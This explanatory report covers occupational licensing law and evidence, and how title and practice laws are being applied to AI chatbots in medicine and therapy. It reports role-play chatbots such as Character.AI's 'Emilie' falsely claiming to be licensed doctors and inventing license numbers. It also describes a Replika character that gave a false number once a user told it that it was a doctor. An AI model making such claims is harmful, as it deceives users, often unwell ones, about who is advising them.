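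The state's dental act did not mention whitening, which did not exist when the legislature passed the act. The board could have written a formal rule, which an independent commission would have had to approve. It could also have asked a court for an injunction, as any resident of the state may. By sending letters instead, it avoided both checks and left each recipient to decide whether to risk prosecution.

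The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law, charged the board with unfair competition in 2010. The board argued that it was protecting the public. The FTC rejected this defense, citing "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists is safe. It ordered the board to stop sending the letters and to tell earlier recipients they could ask a state court for a ruling.

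### What the Supreme Court decided

The board also argued that antitrust law did not apply to it because it was part of the state. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Court had ruled that a state may restrict competition when it acts as a sovereign, for example when its legislature creates a monopoly. But a later case about California's wine merchants set two conditions for states that hand control of a market to private parties. The state must have a clear policy of restricting competition, and it must actively supervise the people who carry out that policy.

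In February 2015, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the supervision requirement also applies to a state board if "a controlling number" of its decision-makers are active in the occupation it regulates. The board was not exempt just because North Carolina called it a state agency. Justice Kennedy's opinion compared such boards to trade associations. He was concerned that professional standards can blend with self-interest in ways that practitioners themselves find hard to notice, though he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

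The supervisor must review the substance of a board decision that restricts competition, not just have the power to review it, and must be able to veto or change the decision. The supervisor must not be active in the market itself. It does not have to follow the board's daily work.

Losing immunity only exposes a board to antitrust law, and a challenger must still show that the board restrained trade unreasonably. The legislature keeps all its powers, so North Carolina could have added teeth whitening to the dental act without risking an antitrust challenge to that change. The Court did not decide whether board members could ever owe damages.

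The ruling matters for any new service that competes with a licensed one. A medical board deciding whether a chatbot's answers count as practicing medicine would be in much the same position as the dental board. It would be applying an old statute to a cheap new competitor of its own members, and it would need state supervision to be sure of antitrust immunity.

### How boards treat outsiders and insiders

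Kennedy's opinion cites an article that likens licensing boards to cartels. One of its two authors, Rebecca Haw Allensworth of Vanderbilt Law School, has gone on to study the boards themselves. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, examined all 1,790 of them and put the share of American workers they regulate at nearly a third. (Surveys that ask people whether they hold a license find about a fifth.)

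A practice act, the statute that requires the license, normally creates the board. The board interprets the statute, writes rules with the force of law, and decides who may join the occupation and who must leave it. Most board members are practitioners, as the Cato Institute's *Book Review* of Allensworth's later work notes. Allensworth explains on Legal Talk Network's *The Licensing Racket Takes Aim at Professional Licensing in America* (2025) that lawyers have created for themselves an even more self-regulatory system than other professions have under their practice acts.

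An occupation often influences licensing before a board exists. In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) found that a state is significantly more likely to regulate an occupation once its members have formed a state association. Among occupations regulated before 1940, licensing came earlier in states where existing workers probably faced more competition. They conclude that public and private interests both played a part. The result on associations is consistent with capture, but an occupation might also organize because its work has become more skilled and more dangerous, which would be a good reason to license it.

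For *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Allensworth attended hundreds of hours of board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*. She argues that boards put up needless barriers for people who want to work and overlook misconduct by people who already have a license. Even boards that want to discipline someone often lack the resources to investigate.

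Part of the explanation may be who decides disciplinary cases. Judges and juries decide most American legal disputes, but licensing boards make the final decisions in professional discipline. Allensworth and Gallagher (2025) point out in *Doctors Playing Lawyers* that board members in every profession except law have no experience in policy, regulation or adjudication.

Incentives probably matter as well. A kiosk that whitens teeth cheaply takes income from many dentists, who notice and complain. An incompetent dentist mostly harms his own patients, who may never realize the work was bad. The board can frighten off a kiosk with a letter, but to remove a dentist it has to gather evidence and take away a colleague's livelihood. So even a well-meaning board could end up strict with outsiders and lenient with dentists.

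Allensworth's fieldwork is good evidence that boards leave dangerous practitioners alone and pursue harmless outsiders, but it does not show how often. Finding out would require counting both kinds of case, and the public records are incomplete. In Tennessee, according to *The Fallen Professional* from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, anyone can look up discipline against health professionals and lawyers on a state website, but not against accountants, funeral directors or real estate agents.

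A board has much less room to interpret a title law broadly. The North Carolina dentists, for example, could not have used one to stop the kiosks from whitening teeth.

### What a license costs

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) try to measure whether licensing does more harm than good overall, which one case cannot show. They used the variation between states, since many occupations are licensed in only some of them (opticians, for example, are licensed in Texas but not in Louisiana). They calculated the licensed share of each occupation in each state from a national survey that has asked workers about licenses since 2015. They then checked whether occupations with an unusually high licensed share in a state also had unusual pay or employment there, given what is normal for that occupation and that state.

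They estimate that moving an occupation from fully unlicensed to fully licensed raises hourly wages by 15 percent and weekly hours by 3 percent but reduces employment by 29 percent. Nearly all of the fall is among members of groups that change occupation often. Employment drops by about half in the quarter of workers most likely to switch and hardly changes in the least mobile half. This makes sense if a license is an investment that takes years to pay off.

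Kleiner and Soltas infer the effect on welfare from people's choices. If fewer people enter an occupation even though it pays more, the burden of qualifying must outweigh the raise for those who stay away. If customers spend less in total on the service, any gain in quality has not made up for the higher price. On this basis, they estimate that licensing destroys about 12 percent of the value that an occupation creates for workers and customers together. Workers bear about 70 percent of the loss. Customers value the licensed service more, whether or not it is better, and this offsets roughly four-fifths of the price increase.

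These estimates are uncertain. The total loss ranges from 8 to 22 percent, depending on how strongly workers prefer particular occupations and how easily customers can find a substitute. Kleiner and Soltas had to take both values from other research. The loss to customers could be zero. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within the same state, the fall in employment was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

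Two of the model's assumptions matter for the choice between licenses and titles. The model leaves out harm to third parties and harm that results when customers misjudge what they need, either of which could justify a license that the model counts as a net loss. It also assumes that workers cannot prove they have trained unless the state requires everyone to train, but a certificate would let them prove it. The 12 percent loss is therefore relative to having no rule, and the loss relative to a good certificate could be larger.

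The estimate also doesn't directly cover doctors or lawyers, because every state licenses them, which leaves no unlicensed state for comparison. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers value a license more in occupations that more states license. If that pattern extends to occupations that every state licenses, a license there raises what customers will pay by 50 percent, enough to make licensing worthwhile. This is an extrapolation, but it is a reason not to apply the 12 percent loss to medicine.

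### The pay premium for a license and for a certificate

Surveys of individual workers allow a more direct comparison of licensing and certification. If licensed workers earn more because they are better trained, or can prove that they are, certified workers should earn a similar premium. If licensed workers earn more because nobody else may do the work, certified workers should earn a much smaller premium.

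Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated the wage premium for a license at 11 to 18 percent, as cited in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020). The premium for a government certificate was much smaller in the later of their two surveys, published in 2013. A newer working paper by Jonathan Hartley and Kleiner, based on worker surveys from 44 countries, finds that license holders earn roughly 6 to 19 percent more than comparable workers, according to Resnick's trade magazine article *What a License Is Actually Worth*.

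The gap between the two premiums suggests, but doesn't prove, that a good part of the license premium comes from keeping others out. License holders may differ from certificate holders in ways that surveys miss, and the two groups often work in different occupations. In *Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing*, Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner used unusually detailed data and found that license holders earn more, are more likely to have a job and are more likely to get health insurance through it. They left open whether license and certificate holders gain from restricted supply or from a reputation that employers value.

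### Customers who read reviews

A premium of 15 percent might be worth paying if licensed work were much better. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in transactions on a large online platform where Americans hire people for home improvement. The platform verified some professionals' licenses and also showed customers' reviews. Customers responded more to the reviews than to the verified license, and a separate consumer survey had similar results. Some evidence suggested that customers treated the two as substitutes. If so, a license would help most when a professional is new and has no reviews.

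Farronato and colleagues also found that states with stricter requirements had less competition and higher prices than states with looser ones, but customer satisfaction and demand were no higher.

The first finding counts at least as much against title protection as against licensing, because many of these customers apparently paid little attention to a verified credential. They may, however, have assumed that everyone on the platform had whatever license the law required. The second finding counts against strict licensing in particular, though here too, as in the German crafts, customers' ratings miss hidden faults.

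A study of Uber drivers avoids part of this problem because it measured how people drove as well as how passengers rated them. Uber usually sends the nearest driver, so passengers and drivers are matched almost at random. The study compared drivers across the border between New York City and New Jersey, and drivers in Houston before and after the city dropped its license requirement. According to CLEAR's *Research: occupational licensing of Uber drivers*, it found no consistent benefit from licensing. In Houston, drivers who joined after the change were indistinguishable in ratings and driving from those who had been licensed. Because Uber already rates its drivers, the study measured what a license adds to a platform's own checks. A license might add more where nobody else is checking.

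The Institute for Justice (2022), which campaigns against licensing, compared Yelp ratings in neighboring states with different rules. Seven of its nine comparisons showed no significant difference, and in the other two the state with the lighter rules had better ratings. The institute has an obvious interest in this result, but it also lists earlier studies that found benefits from licensing, including the study of midwives by Anderson and colleagues, which is the best evidence that a license can save lives.

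### Midwives and maternal deaths, 1900 to 1940

Around 1900, doctors attended about half of American births and midwives most of the rest, nearly always in the mother's home. Over the next four decades, about 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, an infection that birth attendants often carried on their hands and clothes. Twenty-two states began licensing midwives during this period, and Anderson and colleagues had data from before and after the change for 18 of them.

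A difference-in-differences study, using annual death counts transcribed from census publications, found that requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent. Midwives attended only about 40 percent of births before the First World War, so if licensing affected only their patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18 percent.

Other improvements in public health could have produced the same pattern, so Anderson and colleagues tested for this. Maternal deaths were not already falling faster in the states that were about to pass a law. Deaths from influenza, malaria and tuberculosis did not fall when the laws came in. Neither did deaths from tetanus or from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, which should have fallen if everybody was becoming more careful about hygiene. City records gave a similar estimate of 6.7 percent when the analysis allowed each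 city its own trend, although that result is only weakly significant.

The licenses varied widely. Wisconsin required a diploma from a recognized school and an examination, with questions such as how to tell whether a baby is in the normal position. Mississippi required neither, and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they had a reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could qualify by taking basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even this kind of license, the easiest to get, was associated with about 5 percent fewer deaths. States that required a diploma seem to have done better still, but the difference could be due to chance.

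The effect was larger in cities, where by many accounts officials enforced the laws more strictly. It was also larger in states with relatively large Black populations, as one would expect if licensing caused it, because Black mothers were much more likely than white mothers to use a midwife.

Doctors had campaigned for these laws, and many of them wanted to abolish midwifery. They blamed midwives for puerperal fever, although studies at the time found that mothers died at higher rates under doctors' care than under trained midwives' care. Doctors overused forceps and carried infections from their other patients. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence. Judging by who asked for them, these laws look like regulatory capture, but they seem to have saved lives.

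Licensing midwives might also have left poor families with nobody to help at births. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that the number of professional midwives fell, and it may have risen. But they had no data on relatives and neighbors who helped at births without calling themselves midwives, so the total help available could have risen or fallen.

Nobody has compared these licenses with a voluntary certificate. Free classes in hygiene might have achieved some of the same improvement. However, untrained midwives typically attended only one or two births a year, so few of them would probably have come to a class unless the law required it.

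### Where licensing has improved quality

Most other studies of health and safety have found much less of an effect. The table adds two older studies that Anderson and colleagues review, on dentists and on nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who do some of a doctor's work).

| Service | Comparison | Quality | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwifery, 1900–1940 | License or no regulation | 7–8% fewer maternal deaths | Not measured |
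| Dentistry | Stricter or looser licensing | No difference in Air Force recruits' teeth | Higher for basic services |
| Nurse practitioners | With or without the right to prescribe controlled drugs | No difference in infant deaths | Higher for children's checkups where nurses lacked the right |
| Home improvement | Stricter or looser requirements | No gain in customer satisfaction | Higher |
| Uber rides | Licensed or unlicensed drivers | No consistent difference | Not reported |

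One difference is that anyone could deliver babies for money before the midwifery laws, while the studies of dentists and nurse practitioners looked at small changes to a system that already excluded people with no training. Another year of school or more supervision may do little once the worst practitioners are gone. This can't be the whole explanation, since Houston dropped its license requirement and its drivers were no worse.

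The midwifery licenses also targeted a known cause of death. Officials knew that dirty hands killed mothers, and they could teach midwives to wash, to avoid forceps and to recognize when to call a doctor. Deaths from puerperal fever fell by about 8 percent, and deaths from other causes fell by nearly as much, probably because midwives called for help sooner. A test of general competence does not target a specific cause of harm in this way. Someone designing a license for AI medical advice would want to know which errors cause most of the harm and whether an examination can detect them.

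The effects of licensing also depend on how much buyers can find out for themselves and whether they can recover from a bad choice. A homeowner can read reviews of a plumber and hire another if the first is bad. A woman choosing who would deliver her baby at home in 1915 had little to go on besides what her neighbors said, and a bad choice could lead to a fatal infection.

Finally, the license has to leave enough people to do the work. A few lessons from a county nurse took little of a midwife's time. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that, in occupations where licensing differs between states, a typical modern license takes the equivalent of 1.4 years of a worker's time. Anderson and colleagues cite research on child care in which state regulation improved the quality of centers but reduced their number, so some families probably lost a place.

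A license can even increase supply when it opens a market that the law had restricted. Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 in states that began to license midwives who are not nurses. Home births rose by 20 to 30 percent, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. Licensing midwives reduced deaths in the early 1900s, but a century later its main effect was to give women more choice, because childbirth had become far safer and there were fewer deaths to prevent.

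## Chatbots that claim to be doctors: California's title law and Pennsylvania's lawsuit

Every American state licenses doctors, so medicine already has both a protected title and a practice restriction. When chatbots began claiming to be doctors, California and Pennsylvania turned to these existing laws. California extended only its title rules to AI. Pennsylvania sued a chatbot company under the state's full medical practice act, but the complaint is almost entirely about what the chatbot called itself.

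### California's AB 489

California's governor signed AB 489 on October 11, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text, the California Legislature's *Health care professions* (2025), fits on about a page and has four working clauses:

- Clause (a) gives jurisdiction to the board that licenses the profession concerned. The board may ask a court for an injunction and may use any other power it already has.
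- Clause (b) takes the existing rules that stop unlicensed people from using terms such as "M.D." and makes them enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those terms "in the advertising or functionality".
- Clause (c) bans any term or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the system's advice, care, reports or assessments.
- Clause (d) makes each use of a forbidden term or phrase a separate violation.

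Because clause (b) covers functionality as well as advertising, a company can break the law through a sentence its chatbot makes up in a private conversation. Clause (c) covers labels such as "ask our nurses" on an automated chat, which imply that a human nurse is answering even if the software never claims a credential. The bill's author gave a similar example, saying that people should be able to trust that a "nurse advice" line has a licensed nurse on it.

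Clause (d) matters more for software than it would for people because a chatbot can repeat a false claim to thousands of users in a day, far more than the number of patients a human impostor has time to see. The act sets no fine of its own and relies on the penalties in the older title rules.

The licensing boards that enforce the act mostly have experience with people, not software, but they need little technical skill because an investigator only has to ask the chatbot whether it has a license. To get an injunction, a board needs the approval of the director of consumer affairs and then has to persuade a court.

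By mid-July 2025, the bill had passed the Assembly 79 to 0 and cleared four committees with no votes against, according to *Health care professions* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. The committee knew of no opposition. The sponsors were the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, and the state council of the Service Employees International Union, which represents many health workers. Supporters included the state's medical and dental boards, the hospital and insurance group Kaiser Permanente, and the Los Angeles chamber of commerce.

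AB 489 leaves chatbots in business, which makes it look less like regulatory capture, even though doctors sponsored it and doctors' boards enforce it against a cheap competitor. The sponsors' letter lists misdiagnosis, biased data and loss of privacy among the dangers of AI in health care, but the act does not directly address any of them. A chatbot that never calls itself a doctor can misdiagnose people as freely as before. The act's narrow scope may be why nobody opposed it.

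The committee thought existing law already prohibited false claims to a qualification, and that the bill would make it "crystal clear" that this prohibition applied to AI. California also makes it a crime to diagnose or treat anyone without a license. AB 489 neither extends that ban to AI nor exempts AI from it, so a California board could still try a lawsuit like the one Pennsylvania filed a few months later.

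### What "Emilie" told the investigator

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State and its medical board sued Character Technologies in state court. The company runs Character.AI, a website and app where users create characters that a language model plays. According to the department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, and its users have created more than 18 million characters.

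A state investigator opened a free account from Harrisburg, using his government email address, and searched the site for "psychiatry". From the many results he chose Emilie, a character whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if it could assess him itself to see whether medication might help, and it answered that technically it could, because this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, to have practiced for seven years and to be on the British medical register as a specialist in psychiatry. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said that it was licensed there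 too and had once done "a stint in Philadelphia", and it gave its license number as PS306189. That is not a valid Pennsylvania medical license number.

The state objects that Emilie claimed an authority it did not have. The state does not say in its petition that Emilie's advice was bad. The investigator had described common symptoms of depression, and a careful friend might also have suggested an assessment.

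### A practice act against a title offense

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act bars anyone but a medical doctor from practicing medicine, purporting to practice it, or suggesting, through a title such as "physician" or in any other way, that they are allowed to practice it. The first ban covers the work itself and the others cover what people claim about themselves, so the practice act contains a title act, much as Florida's dietetics law does.

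The state accuses the company of "the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery", but it bases this on Emilie's use of the title of psychiatrist, its claim to have a license and the false license number it gave. The state never argues in its petition that discussing depression with a user, or offering to assess him, is itself the practice of medicine.

If the court rules for the state on these grounds alone, Pennsylvania will get roughly what California got from AB 489, without passing a new law. A lawyer TechTarget interviewed expects other states to copy the approach if it works, since they have had similar statutes for decades.

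A broader ruling that Emilie practiced medicine by offering to assess a patient could extend to any chatbot that discusses a user's symptoms, whatever it calls itself. The court would then have created a practice restriction on medical advice from AI in a case where the evidence was about a false credential. That would put Pennsylvania's medical board in much the same position as North Carolina's dental board, except that Pennsylvania's board took its case to a judge.

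The act makes the state's task easier in two ways. The board does not have to show that anyone was hurt. If the court finds unlawful practice, it must forbid the practice "unless and until" the offender gets a license, which a chatbot company cannot do. The petition asks only for an order to stop, not for a fine or damages. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration also announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The court does not seem to have ruled on either request by early December 2026.

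### Whether a disclaimer is a defense

Character.AI told a reporter that its characters are fictional and intended for entertainment and role-play. *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations* (Downard, 2026) quotes the company as saying that every chat carries prominent disclaimers that a character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. The company said it also warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice.

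According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that someone who has been told that a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. This would be a good argument against a user who sued for damages after following Emilie's advice, but it is weaker against Pennsylvania because the state does not have to prove that anybody relied on Emilie or was harmed.

The disclaimers could still help the company argue that Emilie is like an actor who plays a surgeon on television. The actor does not hold himself out as a surgeon, because the audience knows he is acting. However, viewers cannot ask the actor whether he is licensed in their state. The investigator asked Emilie nearly the same question, and Emilie said yes and gave a number. A person who is unwell may well believe such a specific answer to a direct question, despite a general notice that everything is fiction.

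AB 489 has no exception for disclaimers or for fiction. A company could still argue that, on a page full of warnings, the word "doctor" does not imply a real license. Dechert reports that New York's senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would remove part of this defense. Under the bill, a company could not escape liability by telling users that they were dealing with a chatbot, and penalties could reach $15,000 a day.

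### Whether it matters that a user created the character

A user created Emilie, and the company may argue that the user is therefore responsible. The lawyer in TechTarget's article predicted that the company would cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from liability for what their users post.

The false license number appeared in a reply to the investigator, and the company's own model probably made it up. The defense would be strong if a user had instead typed the number into Emilie's public description. Kindroid, a company with a similar product, has explained that when a user asks a character playing a doctor for a license number, the model produces something plausible that fits the role, just as it would invent a patient's history. Kindroid offered this as a defense, since it means that nobody planned the deception, but it also suggests that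 the false claim came from the company's software and not from a user.

A free-speech defense is also possible against both title and practice laws. According to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a federal judge considered the question in May 2025, in a mother's suit against the same company over her son's death. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech, and the parties settled before the judge could return to the question.

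The user does not have to be innocent for either state to hold the company responsible. AB 489 applies to a "person or entity" that deploys a system, which might even cover a user who publishes a doctor character for others to talk to. Pursuing such users would make little practical sense. One site has 18 million characters, and a board could spend years removing them one at a time, while the company can change the model behind all of them.

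### Spotlight PA's test of other chatbots

Other chatbots besides Emilie have posed as doctors. In June 2026, the news organization Spotlight PA repeated the state's experiment on ten other popular companion and role-playing chatbots, as White (2026) describes in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*. On each site, White chose an existing doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one. He then gave it a list of invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

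Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false license number. "Dr. Jenna", an existing character on Talkie with more than 37,000 "connectors", suggested the symptoms might come from depression and asked about family history. It said it had practiced for five years and gave its license number as 12345.

Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. This suggests that a company can prevent the claims a title law prohibits without giving up a general-purpose product.

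When first asked whether it was a doctor, Replika's character said that it could not give advice and recommended seeing a health care provider. But after White told the character that it was a doctor, it gave him a false license number. To comply, a company therefore needs a safeguard that still works when a user tells the character to ignore it.

The test was small, and White was trying to get the chatbots to make the claim. It shows that five companies had not blocked the claim, but not how often chatbots make it in ordinary use. Someone who finds Emilie by searching for "psychiatry", or Dr. Jenna among Talkie's popular characters, is more likely to be misled than someone who has just typed that a character is a doctor. The second user knows where the idea came from, and is hardly the kind of person title laws are meant to protect.

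A legislature could account for this difference by letting a chatbot play a doctor in a story but requiring it to drop the role when a user asks whether it has a real license. AB 489 does not make this distinction. A board that applied it literally might act against harmless role-play, although clause (c) requires that the system be offering care, advice, reports or assessments.

Replika told White that it had "taken measures" in response to valid concerns in the state's lawsuit, but did not say what the measures were. So the lawsuit seems to have influenced at least one company that was not a party to it. Kindroid defended its product as entertainment, and the other three companies did not reply.

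### Who is accountable

Neither law treats the chatbot as someone who can be guilty of an offense. Both make a company answer for what its software claims.

| | California's AB 489 | Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, as used in the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Whoever develops or deploys the system | The company that runs the platform |
| For what | Words implying a license or a licensed human | Claiming to be a licensed doctor |
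| Who enforces it | The board for the profession concerned | The medical board and the Department of State |
| What they can obtain | An injunction, plus the penalties in older title rules | An injunction; separate prosecution is possible |
| The same advice without the title | Not covered | Not at issue, though the act also restricts practice |

Character Technologies both developed and deployed its system, so Pennsylvania did not have to choose between suing a developer and suing a deployer. Many health apps rely on a model that another company built. If such an app calls itself a doctor, AB 489 can be read to make both companies responsible, but it does not say how to divide the responsibility. The model's developer may never have seen the app's instructions to pose as a doctor, but it can train the model to refuse them, which protects the users of every app built on that model.

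A single chatbot character could account for hundreds of violations. If Emilie had claimed a license in one of every hundred interactions, and had done so in California after the act took effect, there would have been 455 violations.

But a large penalty achieves little if the company cannot pay it. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later a coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, told the court their conditions for any buyer, which included removing characters that hold themselves out as doctors, therapists or attorneys, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports.

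In early December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million and that the platform would keep running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that the buyer is a shell company that a venture fund set up in November, and that the hearing on whether to approve the sale was set for December 7 and 8.

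Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, which probably covers Pennsylvania's case. The sale is a bigger complication because an order against Character Technologies may have little effect once someone else runs the platform. The state might have to bring the new owner into the case or sue it separately. Medical boards don't face this problem when they discipline doctors, because a doctor cannot sell his license. A sale is also less of a problem under AB 489, which applies to whoever deploys the system at the time.

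### What a title law leaves alone

A chatbot can comply fully with AB 489 and still give dangerous advice. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that in a study she co-authored, common language models gave diagnoses that doctors judged accurate about 76 percent of the time. She put their error rate at more than double that of an average physician. Newer models may do better, but a title law would apply to them in the same way regardless of their accuracy.

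Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida man has sued OpenAI, alleging that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. AB 489 would apply to a case like this only if the chatbot had also implied that it, or a human behind it, had a license. Otherwise, an injured user has to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

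AB 489 also helps buyers less than title protection for human professionals does, because no AI system can earn a title under it. The law removes a false signal without providing an accurate one, so users can't tell a careful medical chatbot from a careless one, and the lemons problem among chatbots remains.

Removing the false claim to a license may not change people's behavior much either. Many people already take their symptoms to general chatbots that claim no license. Customers on the home-improvement platform that Farronato and colleagues studied also paid less attention to a verified license than to reviews. The title probably matters most to a user who has doubts and asks whether the doctor is real, because a true answer may determine whether that user sees a human doctor.

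Even so, a title rule like California's seems worth having. It forbids a false statement that no honest service needs to make, leading general-purpose chatbots could evidently comply with little difficulty, and nobody loses access to advice. It won't satisfy people who worry about the advice itself. Athni (2026) notes that scholars dispute whether a system with no professional duty to its patients should fill a doctor's role, and how the system describes itself does not settle that dispute. A state that wants to keep AI out of the role has to restrict the practice, as seven states had done for therapy by November 2026 (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*).

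## State bans on therapy by AI

Ruder counts seven states as banning AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. But Tennessee's law is a title rule, because it controls only how companies describe their software. Illinois passed one of the earliest and strictest practice restrictions, and legislators in Rhode Island and California have since borrowed much of its wording.

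### What Illinois counts as therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (*Public Act 104-0054*), which took effect in August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health, and this definition applies regardless of what a company calls its product. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support from people who have had similar troubles, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

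The license must belong to an individual, so neither an AI model nor the company behind it can qualify. That leaves the supervising professional as the only possible license holder, and the act limits what she may delegate:

| Task | May a licensed therapist give it to AI? |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and routine messages | Yes |
| Keeping records and therapy notes | Yes, but recording or transcribing a session requires the client's written consent |
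| Finding trends in anonymized client data | Yes, if she reviews the results |
| Drafting a treatment plan | Only if she reviews and approves it |
| Talking with a client about the client's distress | No |
| Making therapeutic decisions independently | No |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | No |

A client cannot give this consent by accepting a general terms-of-use agreement.

The ban on detecting mental states has no exception for work that a therapist checks. Read literally, it would stop her from using software that flags signs of suicidal thinking in a transcript, even if she reviewed every flag. Yet she may let the same software draft an entire treatment plan. The list of licensed professionals also leaves out physicians, presumably to spare psychiatrists the limits on AI, but read literally, the law could forbid psychiatrists to offer therapy at all.

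The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and, after a hearing, can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not specify whether each conversation is a separate violation. If it is, the maximum penalty for a chatbot with thousands of users in Illinois could be tens of millions of dollars rather than $10,000.

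Illinois avoids some of the trouble that North Carolina had with its dentists by having a department enforce the act instead of a board of therapists. But the law was openly meant to protect the occupation. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a description of the act as shielding patients from unqualified AI products "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioral health providers. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members compete with therapy chatbots, supported the bill. Doctors had similar motives when they campaigned to license midwives, and those licenses still seem to have saved lives, so the motive does not settle whether the act is good.

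### Practice bans and advertising rules in other states

Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026) compares several of these statutes for the app maker Veisund. The table adds Colorado, which Moen does not cover, and Utah, which allows therapy chatbots but regulates them.

| State | Main rule | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a licensed professional may conduct therapy, and AI may not talk with clients therapeutically | Practice restriction |
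| Rhode Island | Nearly the same as Illinois | Practice restriction |
| Vermont | No company may offer mental health services, through AI or otherwise, unless a professional provides them | Practice restriction with an exception for approved research |
| Colorado | A therapist may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations unless she takes part in real time | Practice restriction |
| Nevada | No AI may claim to be a therapist or doctor, and no company may offer one "specifically programmed" to do their work | Both |
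| Tennessee | Nobody may advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | Title rule |
| Utah | A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and its owner may not sell what users type | Neither |

Maximum penalties range from $2,500 per violation in Utah to $15,000 in Nevada, according to Moen. Tennessee's law is the narrowest of the seven that Ruder lists, but it lets injured people sue under the state's consumer protection act, whereas the Illinois act gives users no right to sue.

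The kind of supervision a state requires affects how many AI therapy sessions a therapist can oversee. The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) requires the therapist, the client and the AI system to all interact at the same time. A therapist with 25 hours a week for clients could therefore join 25 hour-long sessions with an AI system, as many as she could hold alone. If the state let her read each transcript afterward instead, and this took ten minutes, she could supervise 150. Colorado's rule is safer, since she can interrupt a bad answer before it does harm, but it prevents AI from adding to the supply of therapy.

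As introduced, the Colorado bill also barred everyone except regulated professionals from offering psychotherapy. It exempted wellness tools that do not treat mental disorders and that disclose they cannot replace clinical care. The bill's sponsor, Gretchen Rydin, said in a statement quoted by Digital Health Insights that the enacted law requires a licensed human to administer all psychotherapy.

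The Illinois act lacks Vermont's exception for research. Without one, a state may forbid the trials that could show whether its ban is justified. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed to exempt clinical research, on the ground that research with safeguards is compatible with protecting consumers.

### California's vetoed bill

California nearly joined these states. SB 903 took its name and much of its structure from the Illinois act. It passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0 in August 2026, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the legislature rarely attempts an override.

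The bill's four co-sponsors were a health workers' union and three associations, representing psychologists, marriage and family therapists, and behavioral health providers. The hospital association, technology companies' lobbyists and the telehealth company Teladoc opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. So did the California Medical Association, which had sponsored AB 489, the state's title rule for AI, a year earlier. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), the doctors' and hospitals' associations argued that existing licensing laws already forbade psychotherapy by AI, and that the bill would also restrict useful software that helps direct patients to the right care.

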